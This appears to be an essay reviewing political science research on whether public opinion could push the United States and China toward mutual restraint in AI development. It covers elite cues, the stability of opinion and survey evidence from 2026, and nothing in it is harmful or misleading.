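# Public opinion and AI restraint: whether voters could constrain leaders or would follow them

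## The question and the older debate about public opinion and foreign policy

In a late September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults said that artificial intelligence is developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Two weeks before the poll, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, President Donald Trump answered that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

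Whether the public's unease could change the government's course is partly a question about mutual restraint, in which rival states each limit how fast or how far they develop AI on condition that the others do too. The condition matters because Trump's stated objection to slowing down is that China would gain. Political scientists have argued for about a century over whether ordinary people hold real opinions on foreign affairs and whether governments heed them. Most of that research, like most of the evidence on AI, concerns the United States and may not apply to other countries.

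### From concern to a kept agreement

For public pressure to produce mutual restraint, six things have to happen. People have to be concerned about AI, prefer mutual restraint to racing, and care enough about that preference for it to affect their votes. Leaders have to notice, and the rival governments have to reach an agreement and then keep it. If the concern already exists and each of the other five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five happening is about one in three. These odds are only illustrative, but they show how a large majority in a poll can coexist with a small chance of a treaty.

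Americans are plainly concerned about AI, but it is less clear whether their concern lasts when a trusted leader dismisses it. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or other prominent figure that people use to decide what they think. Trump gave one when he attributed warnings about AI to unnamed "negative forces". Republican voters' reaction to him that September is therefore a test of how firm the concern is.

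People who worry about AI may still want their country to race to develop it. In the same AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People can rate both goals as important, so although these ratings seem encouraging for restraint, they don't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

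The choice may depend on the frame, a description of an issue that emphasizes some considerations over others. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is a rivalry frame, which presents AI as a contest that must be won against another state. A shared-danger frame presents AI as a threat to all countries. *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, used one in November 2026 when it warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article did not call for slowing down. If talk of a race with China weakens support for restraint, concern about AI may not lead voters to prefer restraint. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different information or wording to see how it changes their answers. One might tell half the sample that China is catching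 up in AI, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether the two countries should slow down together.

A politician has little reason to act on a public preference that never changes a vote. But politicians can respond before any votes change, by acting on latent opinion, which is what they expect the public would think if an issue became prominent, as opposed to what polls show now. A senator who backs limits on AI in a quiet year, for fear of what voters would say after a serious accident, is responding to latent opinion. Responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes because public opinion has changed, is therefore hard to measure, because some of the pressure on politicians never appears in a poll. Studying whether governments respond to opinion on AI at all would test both the influence of votes and the influence of latent opinion.

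The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have so far agreed to little restraint. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs pointed out that China's record of the meeting adds little detail. The same week, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A rule about who takes part in military decisions limits how AI is used,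 but not how fast or how far either country develops it.

Two questions bear on whether a fuller agreement could be reached and last. The first is whether voters would punish a leader for signing it, or for breaking it later. Political scientists call the penalty for breaking a public commitment an audience cost. The second is whether restraint can be mutual if the Chinese public presses its leaders less than the American public presses its own.

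The chain is only one route to restraint. Governments might also restrain AI because their own officials fear it, or because they want something else from the other side. An agreement would not by itself prove that voters had brought it about, and the same problem of inference recurs throughout the older research.

### The Almond–Lippmann consensus

The hope that a worried public might slow an AI race draws on an old liberal argument. Thinkers from Kant and Bentham onward expected accountability to the public to restrain leaders who would otherwise make war. Realists, who regard conflict between states as normal, replied that most people have too little experience of foreign affairs to judge them well, and that a strong public voice would endanger the secrecy and flexibility diplomacy needs. By the 1960s, the sceptical view largely prevailed among American scholars. It is now called the Almond–Lippmann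 consensus, after the political scientist Gabriel Almond and the journalist Walter Lippmann, and it holds that public opinion on foreign policy is volatile, incoherent and of little influence.

In *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1992) separated three claims and reviewed the evidence for each. The claims are that public opinion swings too much to support a steady policy, that people's views on different issues lack a coherent structure, and that opinion hardly affects what governments do.

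In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann argued that most people are too busy earning a living to become the informed citizens democratic theorists imagine. He thought they act on "pictures in the head", which seldom match reality in foreign countries. He did not expect newspapers to correct these pictures. He had studied how the *New York Times* covered the Russian revolution, and this left him pessimistic about journalism, his own profession.

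Lippmann had become much more pessimistic by the time of *Essays in the Public Philosophy* (1955). He now saw the public as powerful as well as ignorant. He wrote that it had imposed a veto on officials who usually knew better, and had made governments too pacifist in peace and too bellicose in war. Mass opinion, in his words, had become "a dangerous master of decision when the stakes are life and death". He proposed strengthening the executive.

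Almond worked from the opinion polls that had become available since the 1930s. In *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950), he worried that Americans would withdraw from world affairs, as many policy makers thought they had done after 1919. He saw a thin layer of internationalism over a deep indifference, and thought the instability of mass "moods" was perhaps the gravest general problem policy makers faced. In 1956 he told an audience at the National War College that the public is often "apathetic when it should be concerned, and panicky when it should be calm".

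Much of this rested on a single poll item, which asked people to name the most important issue of the day. William Caspary raised this serious objection in 1970. Answers to such a question can swing wildly while people's views on each issue stay the same, because their attention shifts. Similarly, a fall in the number of people who name AI as a top problem would be some evidence of its weight in an election, but very little evidence of whether they still want it to slow down.

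The evidence that opinion lacked structure came mainly from Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers across a range of domestic and foreign issues. Positions on one issue somewhat predicted positions on another among candidates for Congress, but barely did among the general public. The public's answers were also unstable over time. What people said in 1956 only modestly predicted what they said two years later, and predicted their 1960 answers even less well. Converse concluded that many of these responses were "non-attitudes", given by people who had no settled view on the question.

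Warren Miller and Donald Stokes found in 1963 that constituents' views influenced members of the House of Representatives less on foreign policy than on domestic issues. Bernard Cohen interviewed State Department officials and found that they thought of the public, when they thought of it at all, as something to educate. "To hell with public opinion," one of them told him. Holsti cautioned against concluding too much from this, since Cohen had interviewed the people whom elections affected least. Most case studies of major decisions never mentioned public opinion, but there are several possible explanations, including that officials had already adjusted to what the public would accept and saw no need to say so.

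### Vietnam and the reopened debate

The Vietnam War shook the consensus in two ways. It discredited the idea that a president with a free hand would govern foreign affairs more wisely. Lippmann, who had asked for such a president, became a leading critic of Lyndon Johnson's war and eventually judged the public more enlightened than the administration. The war also made scholars distrust the standard polls, which mostly asked whether people supported current policy. Sidney Verba and his colleagues asked a wider set of questions and found support both for Johnson's policy and for negotiating an end to the war. A poll that asked only about Johnson's policy would have made the country look hawkish. A single question about AI and China could mislead in the same way.

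New research addressed all three claims. On volatility, John Mueller showed that opposition to the wars in Korea and Vietnam had risen along with battle deaths, a crude but not random way to judge a war. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gathered more than 6,000 questions that major pollsters had asked since the 1930s, almost a fifth of them more than once, and counted a difference of six percentage points between surveys as a change. By that test, opinion was mostly stable, on foreign policy as much as on domestic policy, and abrupt shifts tended to follow wars, crises and other events that a sensible person would take into account. Totals can hide changes in individual views, since a public that splits evenly in two surveys could in theory have swapped sides completely in between. But Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz surveyed the same people more than once in the late 1980s, while relations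 with the Soviet Union were changing quickly, and found their attitudes very steady too.

Public opinion on foreign policy had seemed to lack structure partly because earlier scholars tried to measure it on a single scale from isolationist to internationalist. Eugene Wittkopf, working with surveys from 1974 to 1986, found that he needed two scales, one for support for a militant United States role abroad and one for support for a cooperative role. The scales are separate, so a person can score high on both. If attitudes to AI work the same way, a person can without contradiction want both to stay ahead of China and to have a treaty with it, and a poll that forces a choice between the two will misdescribe that person. None of this research found a well-informed public. People seemed to use a few general beliefs, such as a taste for toughness, to work out answers on matters they knew little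 about.

The claim about influence was the hardest to settle and matters most for AI. The most relevant study in Holsti's review is Thomas Graham's 1989 work on arms control, the closest precedent for mutual restraint. Graham combined more than 500 opinion surveys with primary documents on four cases: the international control of atomic energy, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile agreements, and SALT II. He concluded that opinion had mattered at every stage, from getting an issue onto the agenda to carrying out a treaty, and that its influence varied with the size of the majority. He distinguished bare majorities (50–59%) from "consensus" (60–69%), "preponderant" support (70–79%) and near unanimity (80% and above). The 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast would fall in his "consensus" band, but this comparison makes the AI figure look stronger than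 it is, because it measures worry about speed rather than support for a policy.

Other research described leaders who anticipated how voters would react. In the summer of 1965 George Ball, an official arguing against escalation in Vietnam, showed President Johnson's advisers a chart that plotted public opinion against American casualties in the Korean War. He predicted that the public would not support a long and inconclusive war. This was a good argument from latent opinion, but Johnson escalated anyway.

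Holsti thought every part of the consensus had been damaged, but he stressed that scholars knew far more about what the public believed than about what difference those beliefs made. Holsti (1996) still called the debate far from over, while pointing to growing evidence that public attitudes are quite stable.

### Three claims that can come apart

The public's competence and its power are separate parts of the consensus, so evidence that the public is sensible does not show that it is powerful. In 1955 Lippmann believed the public was badly informed and much too strong. A decade later, scholars in the consensus that bears his name agreed with him about the public's competence but thought it had almost no power.

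A public can also have coherent opinions and still have little influence on policy. Robert Hilderbrand studied American foreign policy from 1897 to 1921 and found that presidents and their advisers discussed public opinion only after they had made their decisions. That timing would limit the public's influence whether its opinions were wise or foolish, steady or fickle. In interviews about the 1984 withdrawal of the Marines from Lebanon, Philip Powlick found that public opinion influenced many mid-level officials and formed the basis of several recommendations to leave, but had little effect on Ronald Reagan or his secretary of state, George Shultz.

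Opinions can also have stability without structure, or the reverse. Someone may give the same answers for twenty years without any two of them fitting together. Or a party's supporters may hold a consistent set of views and change the whole set when their leader does, which could plausibly happen with AI.

A close match between opinion and policy doesn't show whether leaders followed the public or the public followed them. Alan Monroe compared the two for 1960 to 1974 and found that policy agreed with majority preference in almost two-thirds of 222 cases, and in 92% of those that concerned foreign policy. One of his explanations was that leaders can manipulate people especially easily on foreign affairs, in which case the policies matched because the public had moved toward the government. Page and Shapiro addressed the order of events more directly by looking at what happened after opinion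 changed. Where policy then changed as well, it moved in the same direction as opinion 66% of the time overall and 62% of the time on foreign policy. This is better evidence that opinion influences policy, but it isn't proof, because a government can stage the events that change people's minds.

Current views on AI restraint divide along the same lines. One is that people take much of their opinion about AI from the leaders they trust, so their concern will shift toward whatever those leaders say. Another is that people hold fairly steady preferences, and these limit leaders, who suffer politically, or expect to, if they stray too far from them. The third is that policy depends on the legislators, officials, military leaders, donors and company heads whose support a leader needs to carry it out, whatever the wider public thinks.

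## The view that publics follow their leaders

If people take their views on AI from leaders they trust, the share of Americans who think it is developing too fast, now 64%, could be much smaller in a year. The most influential account of how leaders shape opinion is *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller. People can reasonably look to politicians they already trust, because there are far more issues than anyone has time to study. Zaller worked out who would hear cues from politicians, who would accept them, and how poll results would change.

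### From a leader's remark to a poll answer

Zaller called his model Receive-Accept-Sample, after its three steps. People first have to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it. The more closely they follow politics, the more messages they receive.

People who hear an argument then accept or reject it. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, reproduces Zaller's rule that people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Trump, for example, claims that a slowdown would hand AI to China. A Democrat who follows the news closely will recognize the claim as his and probably reject it. A Democrat who ignores the news may hear the same claim from a colleague, with no party label, and find it sensible.

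Whatever people accept joins a store of "considerations", the reasons they might have for leaning one way or the other. When a pollster asks a question, people average the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, used this idea to explain why people often change their answers from one interview to the next, and why trivial changes to a questionnaire alter the results. They attributed unstable answers to people having several conflicting views, whereas Converse had attributed them to people having no real view.

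Leaders can therefore change opinion by changing the mix of considerations. Zaller's chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"* warns against picturing this as a conversion. In an invented example, a woman has six worried thoughts about AI and two about beating China, and she answers pollsters from whichever comes to mind first. She will say that AI should slow down three times out of four. If a year of speeches gives her four more thoughts about China, she will say it only half the time. She still has all her worries, yet polls of a thousand people like her would show support for a slowdown falling from 75% to 50%.

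The first two steps combine in a product rule, which Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, writes as:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that they receive it, multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they do. People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to receive a message, but less likely to accept it if it comes from the other party. The table uses invented numbers to apply this rule to the message that America must win the AI race, for people who don't yet agree with it.

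| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it from own party's leaders | Resulting chance of change | Chance of accepting it when only the other party backs it | Resulting chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% | 9% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle | 50% | 90% | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 90% | 81% | 10% | 9% |

When people's own party leaders back a message, those who follow politics most closely change their opinions the most. If only the other party backs it, the largest change is among people who pay moderate attention, because less attentive people rarely hear the message and more attentive people dismiss it.

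Repetition changes which group is easiest to persuade. Suppose the other party repeated the message until it reached 60% of the inattentive, 80% of the middle group and 95% of the attentive. If each group were still as likely to accept the message on hearing it, their chances of changing their minds would be 48%, 40% and about 10%, so the inattentive would now be the easiest to persuade. A single remark by a president and a year-long campaign could therefore change the minds of quite different people.

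### When leaders agree and when parties split

If the leaders of both parties back a policy, few people have a partisan reason to resist it, and support is higher among people who pay more attention to politics. Zaller called this the mainstream effect. If the parties' leaders disagree, attentive Republicans and attentive Democrats move apart, while inattentive people in both parties stay closer together. He called this the polarization effect.

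Zaller's chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* begins with President Nixon's announcement of wage and price controls in late summer 1971. The controls were a sharp departure from his administration's policy, and commentators across the political spectrum praised him. Researchers at Columbia University were surveying political activists at the time. Support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists, who tended to favor controls already, barely changed their views. In Gallup surveys, public support rose by about 10 points over the following weeks. Republican activists presumably knew their party's objections to price controls better than most people did, yet they reversed their position faster than the public.

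In 1964 the message in favor of the Vietnam War was strong, and a competing message against it was only emerging. Over the next two years, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, considers this the clearest evidence that opinion depends on what leaders say. It is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions if liberals had simply been thinking the war through for themselves.

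Zaller also points to views that go together without any obvious logic. Among well-informed registered voters in 2008, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27% of everyone else. Shared values might conceivably explain that, but they can't easily explain why the parties switched places on the budget deficit. In 2007, when George W. Bush was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it a very important problem. In 2011, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more likely to. Both times the gap between the parties was widest among the best informed.

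These comparisons can't rule out every other cause. Levendusky (2009) ran experiments that varied how divided the parties' leaders appeared to be. The experiments confirmed that division among leaders causes voters to hold more consistent attitudes, though the effect was small.

### Casualties, campaigns and contradictory cues

War should be a hard case for this view, because people might be expected to judge a war by its cost in lives. Mueller's findings on Korea and Vietnam suggested that they do, but support might instead fall when leaders disagree. *Assuming the Costs of War* (Berinsky 2007) used surveys from the Second World War and Iraq to test whether people judge wars by their casualties. In 2004 Berinsky asked Americans how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq, then told some of them the true number. Learning it made no real difference to their support for the war.

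Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) uses the Second World War to compare a divided leadership with a united one. In January 1941, American leaders were divided over how far to help Britain. Berinsky measured how much people knew at the time with questions such as where the Greek and Italian armies were fighting, and measured their loyalty to Franklin Roosevelt by their 1940 vote and their approval of him. The best-informed supporters and opponents of Roosevelt differed most. After Pearl Harbor, members of Congress from both parties backed the war. The public followed them despite the war's terrible toll, according to Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, a summary of Berinsky's 2007 article. The polling blog Mystery Pollster relayed surveys that showed no fall in support around the Battle of the Bulge, one of the bloodiest of the war for American troops. The attack on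 Pearl Harbor itself mattered less than is commonly believed. Berinsky found that support for intervention had already been rising in response to how American leaders described the fighting abroad.

The Iraq War fits this view less well. Voters divided over the war by party, but many Democratic voters opposed it while few of their own leaders were speaking against it. Berinsky argues that these voters took a cue from Bush and did the opposite. The Monkey Cage's *Partisan Identity and Foreign Policy* describes Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino's argument that some Democrats and independents took their cue from foreign leaders, whose opposition American news media reported widely. Both explanations could apply to AI. Some Democrats may turn against a race with China because Trump promotes it, and others may listen to scientists or company heads who lead neither party.

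Voters may agree with the politicians they support because they chose politicians who share their views, or because they adopted the views of politicians they already supported. Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, tested these explanations using surveys that interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent. If voters choose candidates for their policies, people who already agreed with a candidate on the issue should become more supportive of that candidate. If voters follow leaders, people who already liked the candidate should adopt the candidate's policy.

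Gabriel Lenz found that voters mostly followed their leaders. One of his cases is the 2000 US presidential election, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market and Al Gore opposed it. As the campaign went on, people's opinions of the plan matched their choice of candidate more closely. Most people had kept their candidate and changed their opinion of the plan once they learned his position, although the closer match made it look as if the issue was winning votes.

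If voters take their positions from leaders, they are less likely to force a policy on AI, but leaders also gain only so much by persuading them. Zaller accepts Lenz's evidence that partisans who adopt a leader's position give it little weight when they vote. In his words, they "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." He adds that Lenz studied only a few cases over short periods, so people may come to care about their party's positions with time.

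Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, asked about 1,300 people for their views on ten policies, including a higher minimum wage. Some heard that Trump supported the liberal position, others heard that he supported the conservative one, and the rest heard nothing about him. Trump had made statements in both directions, so the experiment could vary his position without lying to anyone. Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard was his, even when it was the liberal one. The effect was strongest among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who called themselves conservatives and people who knew little about politics.

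Zaller expects poorly informed people to miss most cues. That last group seems to contradict him because an experiment delivers the cue to everybody. In the product rule, this raises the chance of reception to nearly 100%, so only acceptance varies. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope therefore show what people would do with a cue if they noticed it. Outside an experiment, many of those who would follow Trump most readily on AI may never hear what he said about it.

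### Where leaders' influence runs out

Leaders could influence opinion even if Zaller is wrong about whom they influence. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais 2005) tested his model on the Canadian election of 1988, in which the main issue was a proposed free-trade agreement with the United States, using a survey of 3,609 voters over the 47 days of the campaign. As the model implies, politically aware people were better at identifying where the parties stood on ties with the United States. Of the most aware third, 65% could do so, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But awareness did not strengthen the link between people's leanings and their opinion of the agreement. Among those inclined against it, the estimated chance of supporting it fell over the campaign by 66 percentage points for the least aware and 55 for the most aware, whereas Zaller's model implies that the most aware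 should have moved more.

Peter Enns offers a reason why attentive and inattentive people might move together. Suppose that two-thirds of the messages on an issue lean one way. Someone who hears nine-tenths of the messages and someone who hears one-tenth will both, on average, hear the same two-to-one balance. If people respond mainly to that balance rather than to the number of messages they hear, both should shift in the same direction at the same time. Enns found this pattern in attitudes to the Vietnam War and to defense spending. His finding undermines Zaller's account of attention, but it is consistent with leaders moving everyone's opinions at once. It is also consistent with events moving them, since the public learns of casualties and bombings through the same news.

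Leaders can also change opinion more on some issues than on others. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* that experiments on elite cues have conflicting results because most test one issue at a time. In their account, a cue's effect depends on how many people disagree with the experts beforehand and how far the parties' voters have already split. If nine in ten people agree with the experts, another endorsement can win over only the remaining tenth. The information in a message should matter more than who delivers it until the parties' voters split, after which people look to the messenger's party and take in less of the information.

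Experts and politicians could have their greatest influence on public opinion about AI at different times, which makes that opinion harder to predict. An expert warning should persuade the most people while Republicans and Democrats feel much the same about AI. Once AI becomes a party issue, the same warning may persuade mainly people whose party agrees with it.

The effect of foreign policy cues also seems to vary by audience. *Elite Cues or Social Cues*, published in Epicenter by Harvard's Weatherhead Center, reports experiments in which the influence of party elites differed dramatically from issue to issue. Trump voters cared much less than others about what party elites in Washington thought. People also moved toward a position when they heard that most other respondents held it. If these findings apply to AI, news that a majority of Americans want a slowdown could increase support for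 one, and a Republican senator might struggle to pull Trump's voters away from him.

Arguments can still persuade people who know that their party's leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. These cues shifted people's views, but the messages were about as persuasive with the cues as without them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and confirmed the result.

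Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, explains that people treated the cue and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combined them. As an invented example, if a good argument for slowing AI adds 5 points to support among Republicans and hearing of Trump's opposition takes away 10, support among those who hear both would fall by 5 points instead of 10. The experiment favored arguments in one respect, because it presented the leaders' positions without the talking points that friendly media usually supply. In politics, an argument has to compete with those as well as the cue.

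Some opinions hardly change. Zaller discusses a study by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who found that Americans' views on abortion were almost as stable between 1982 and 1997 as their party loyalties. As the parties took opposing sides, some people who cared about abortion and followed politics closely changed their party rather than their opinion. How far voters would follow their leaders on AI therefore depends a great deal on whether the issue is more like the budget deficit, on which people take their party's word, or more like abortion.

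Zaller now thinks he overstated the power of leaders, partly because they choose their cues with the public in mind. In 1963 President Kennedy told a friendly journalist that America had no "prayer of staying in Vietnam", but that he couldn't give up territory to the Communists and still win re-election. So he never tried to persuade the public to accept a withdrawal. If politicians stay silent when they expect to fail, researchers who study only the cues they give will overestimate how persuasive they are. Experiments that assign cues at random, such as Barber and Pope's, reduce this problem, but it remains a concern for evidence from real wars and campaigns.

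Leaders may also lose influence as people learn more. *Reality Asserts Itself* (Baum and Groeling 2010), a study of news coverage and opinion during the Iraq war from 2003 to 2007, argues that a president has the most influence over how people see a conflict in its early stages, when the government knows much more than the public does. As people gather information, they become more open to rival accounts. With AI, millions of Americans can judge a chatbot from experience, but they have to rely on others to tell them how close China is to catching up or what the most advanced unreleased systems can do. Leaders should therefore find it easier to change what people think about the race with China than what they think about the AI they use.

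### What the view implies for AI

On the follow-the-leader view, Americans' concern about AI is widespread but weakly held. It is widespread because warnings have come from many sources, often without a party label that would give half the country a reason to reject them. A worried answer to a pollster, though, may reflect only the balance of what someone has heard lately, and few people have had to defend their concern against a leader they admire or decide what they would give up for it. If the view is right, small changes in wording should shift poll results considerably, and asking about China just beforehand should make people think about competition. Experiments on the framing of AI can test both predictions.

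If publics follow their leaders, concern about AI should split by party once leaders give clear and opposing cues. Trump's dismissal of the warnings in September 2026 was such a cue, though he had much less united support than Nixon had in 1971. Zaller's model predicts that the Republicans who follow politics most closely should move first, so a poll of all Republicans taken within weeks could miss much of the change. If Enns is right, attentive and inattentive Republicans should shift together. Neither account could easily explain the result if attentive Republicans knew where Trump stood, heard the same case from other Republican leaders for months, and remained as worried as before. That would suggest that views on AI had become hard for leaders to change, more like views on abortion than views on the deficit.

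The largest shift should come if both parties adopt the rivalry frame. Attentive Democrats would reject "whoever wins AI wins" as Trump's slogan, but they would have much less reason to resist it if their own leaders repeated it. In the table's invented figures, their chance of adopting the view would rise from 9% to 81%. With enough repetition, the message would also reach inattentive people, and nearly everyone could move toward supporting a race, even if they still worried about AI.

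But the same reasoning applies to restraint. If leaders of both parties described AI as a danger that America shares with China, support for an agreement should spread just as widely. If Trump signed one, he could probably bring many Republicans with him. Nixon did so with price controls, and Republicans in Barber and Pope's experiment followed Trump when they heard that he backed a liberal policy. A public that follows its leaders would leave him free to race or to sign, with little pressure to do either. If Lenz is right, few of the voters who changed their minds with him would change their votes.

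## The view that publics hold steady preferences that limit leaders

In the 1980s Ronald Reagan tried to persuade Americans to support the contras, guerrillas fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. He wore a T-shirt that read "I'm a contra too" and compared the guerrillas to America's Founding Fathers. Jentleson (2017), in *Public Opinion and Donald Trump's Foreign Policy*, writes that the polls shifted only slightly and Reagan had to settle for aid and covert operations instead of more direct military action.

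Some political scientists think presidents fail to sway the public because people's preferences are rooted in values that speeches can't easily change. Kennedy felt bound by such preferences over Vietnam. If Americans' wish to slow AI down is rooted in such values, talk of beating China would probably do little to weaken it, and a president who kept racing China would risk losing votes.

### How individual errors can cancel out

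Most people know little about politics. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus (2003) reports that only about one in four Americans in a 1992 survey could identify Tom Foley as Speaker of the House. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro considered how such a public could still hold steady views, and they called collective opinion "stable (though not immovable), meaningful, and indeed rational".

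They argue that any one answer to a pollster mixes a lasting preference with some error. A person may mishear the question, or may have just read an alarming headline and feel differently next week. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, an earlier statement of the argument, Page and Shapiro (1988) explain that such errors push some people one way and some the other, so they largely cancel out when the pollster adds up the answers.

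Suppose that 600 people in a sample of 1,000 want to slow AI down and 400 don't, and that each has a one-in-five chance of randomly giving the wrong answer. About 120 supporters of a slowdown will answer as opponents, and about 80 opponents will answer as supporters. The poll will show 56% in favor instead of 60%, which is still a clear majority. If the pollster asks the same people again a month later, about a third of them will give a different answer, but the total will again be about 56%. Anyone who followed individuals, as Converse did, would see a public that kept changing its mind, even though overall support was steady.

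The argument fails when the errors all go in the same direction. Suppose everyone hears a false report that China is weeks away from an unbeatable AI system. One in five supporters of a slowdown now answers against it, and no opponent mistakenly answers for it. Only 120 people give the wrong answer, compared with 200 before, but support falls to 48%, which is no longer a majority. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the same proportion of people would make the same error.

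*Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* (Miller 1994) shows both the strength and the weakness of this reasoning. Miller took 127 multiple-choice tests from his own classes and graded the most common answer to each question as if one imaginary student had given it. The average real student got about 62% right, while the imaginary student got about 87% and beat the class average on every test. But some questions had an appealing wrong option that drew far more than its share of answers, and the same thing happened when Miller reused those questions with later classes. When people are more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group makes a wrong majority more likely.

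Page and Shapiro most feared errors of this kind in foreign affairs. Governments control much of the information about other countries, and officials have reasons to portray a rival as aggressive whatever the facts. If officials exaggerated China's progress in AI, people's errors would all lean toward racing. Likewise, if scientists overstate the dangers of AI, nearly everyone who hears their warnings will err toward restraint, and a steady majority for a slowdown would be mistaken.

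Scott Althaus also objects that knowledge is very unevenly spread. In the 1992 survey, the best-informed quarter of respondents averaged 15.6 correct answers out of 18 and the worst-informed quarter averaged 2.5. If some kinds of people know less than others, their errors may not be random, and polls will reflect some groups' interests better than others'. He complained that few researchers had tested whether errors cancel out in surveys, and that the tests had produced mixed results.

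Public opinion was strikingly stable in the repeated polls that Page and Shapiro gathered. By their six-point test, opinion did not change on 58% of 1,128 questions, and nearly half of the changes were smaller than 10 points. Rapid reversals were rarer still, appearing on only 31 of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal them.

But stable overall opinion doesn't prove that people think for themselves. Page and Shapiro acknowledge that their data can't separate citizens who weigh a policy's benefits and drawbacks from those who take cues from people they trust. They also found that some very large shifts in opinion followed news reports of what experts and commentators had said. When arms control experts said that SALT II would help the Soviet Union gain missile superiority, the public tended to turn against the treaty. Expert criticism could turn the public against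 an AI agreement with China in the same way.

### Purposes, values and peers

A public that distinguishes between policies its leaders promote equally hard would be better evidence of independent judgment. Bruce Jentleson looked for this in *The Pretty Prudent Public* (1992), a study of American opinion on military force after the Vietnam War. He found that support depended on what the force was for. Americans were more willing to use it to restrain a state that was acting aggressively abroad, as in the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, than to change another country's government, as in Reagan's effort against the Sandinistas.

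The distinction held up in later cases. Jentleson and Britton (1998), in *Still Pretty Prudent*, added post-Cold War conflicts and a third purpose, humanitarian intervention, and again found that the main objective best explained why support varied. Eichenberg (2005), in *Victory Has Many Friends*, compared 22 episodes from the early 1980s to the Iraq war and reached a similar conclusion about the initial level of support for each.

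If attitudes to AI work the same way, support for an AI race may depend on its purpose. Americans might back AI development meant to stop China from using AI against them, but be less supportive of a race for dominance. This is a guess based on another field, and surveys that ask people to weigh safety against beating China can test it more directly.

Jentleson's pattern might also reflect whether leaders agreed. Politicians may find it easier to unite against an invasion than behind a plan to overthrow a government, and Congress was bitterly divided over the contras. The public could have been following its leaders, who agreed about some purposes and not others. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a case in which leaders agreed but the public didn't.

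During the war in Gaza in July 2014, many Democratic voters did not share their party leaders' position. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, point out that prominent Republicans and Democrats both defended Israel, and that the Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas. Zaller's mainstream effect implies that voters in both parties should have agreed with them. Republicans did, with 60% blaming Hamas for the violence in a Pew poll. Among Democrats, 29% blamed Hamas and 26% blamed Israel. In a Gallup poll that week, more Democrats called Israel's actions unjustified (47%) than justified (31%).

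Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff think people may lack information about the world but still have principles, so they start from their own beliefs and then look to others they trust, who need not be politicians. In all five of their experiments, which Epicenter reported, cues from social peers were at least as strong as cues from political elites. This matters for AI because people's neighbors, coworkers and relatives also have experience of it. A Republican whose friends have all lost work to AI has a reason to doubt Trump's optimism about it, even without hearing one from a Democrat.

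These results are better evidence that the public is independent than that it is steady. People who take cues from one another could all change their minds together, and a peer's opinion may have started with a politician the peer admires. Kertzer and Zeitzoff warn that disinformation can spread from below, through fake accounts posing as ordinary citizens, as well as from above. The Gaza polls better support the view that values limit leaders, but many Americans already had firm opinions about that conflict, and far fewer have had decades to form opinions about AI.

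### The public as a thermostat

Even people whose values never change may give pollsters different answers as policy changes. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995) describes a public that asks for more of a policy when it has too little and for less once it has too much, much as a thermostat turns the heat on when a room is colder than its setting and off once the room is warm enough.

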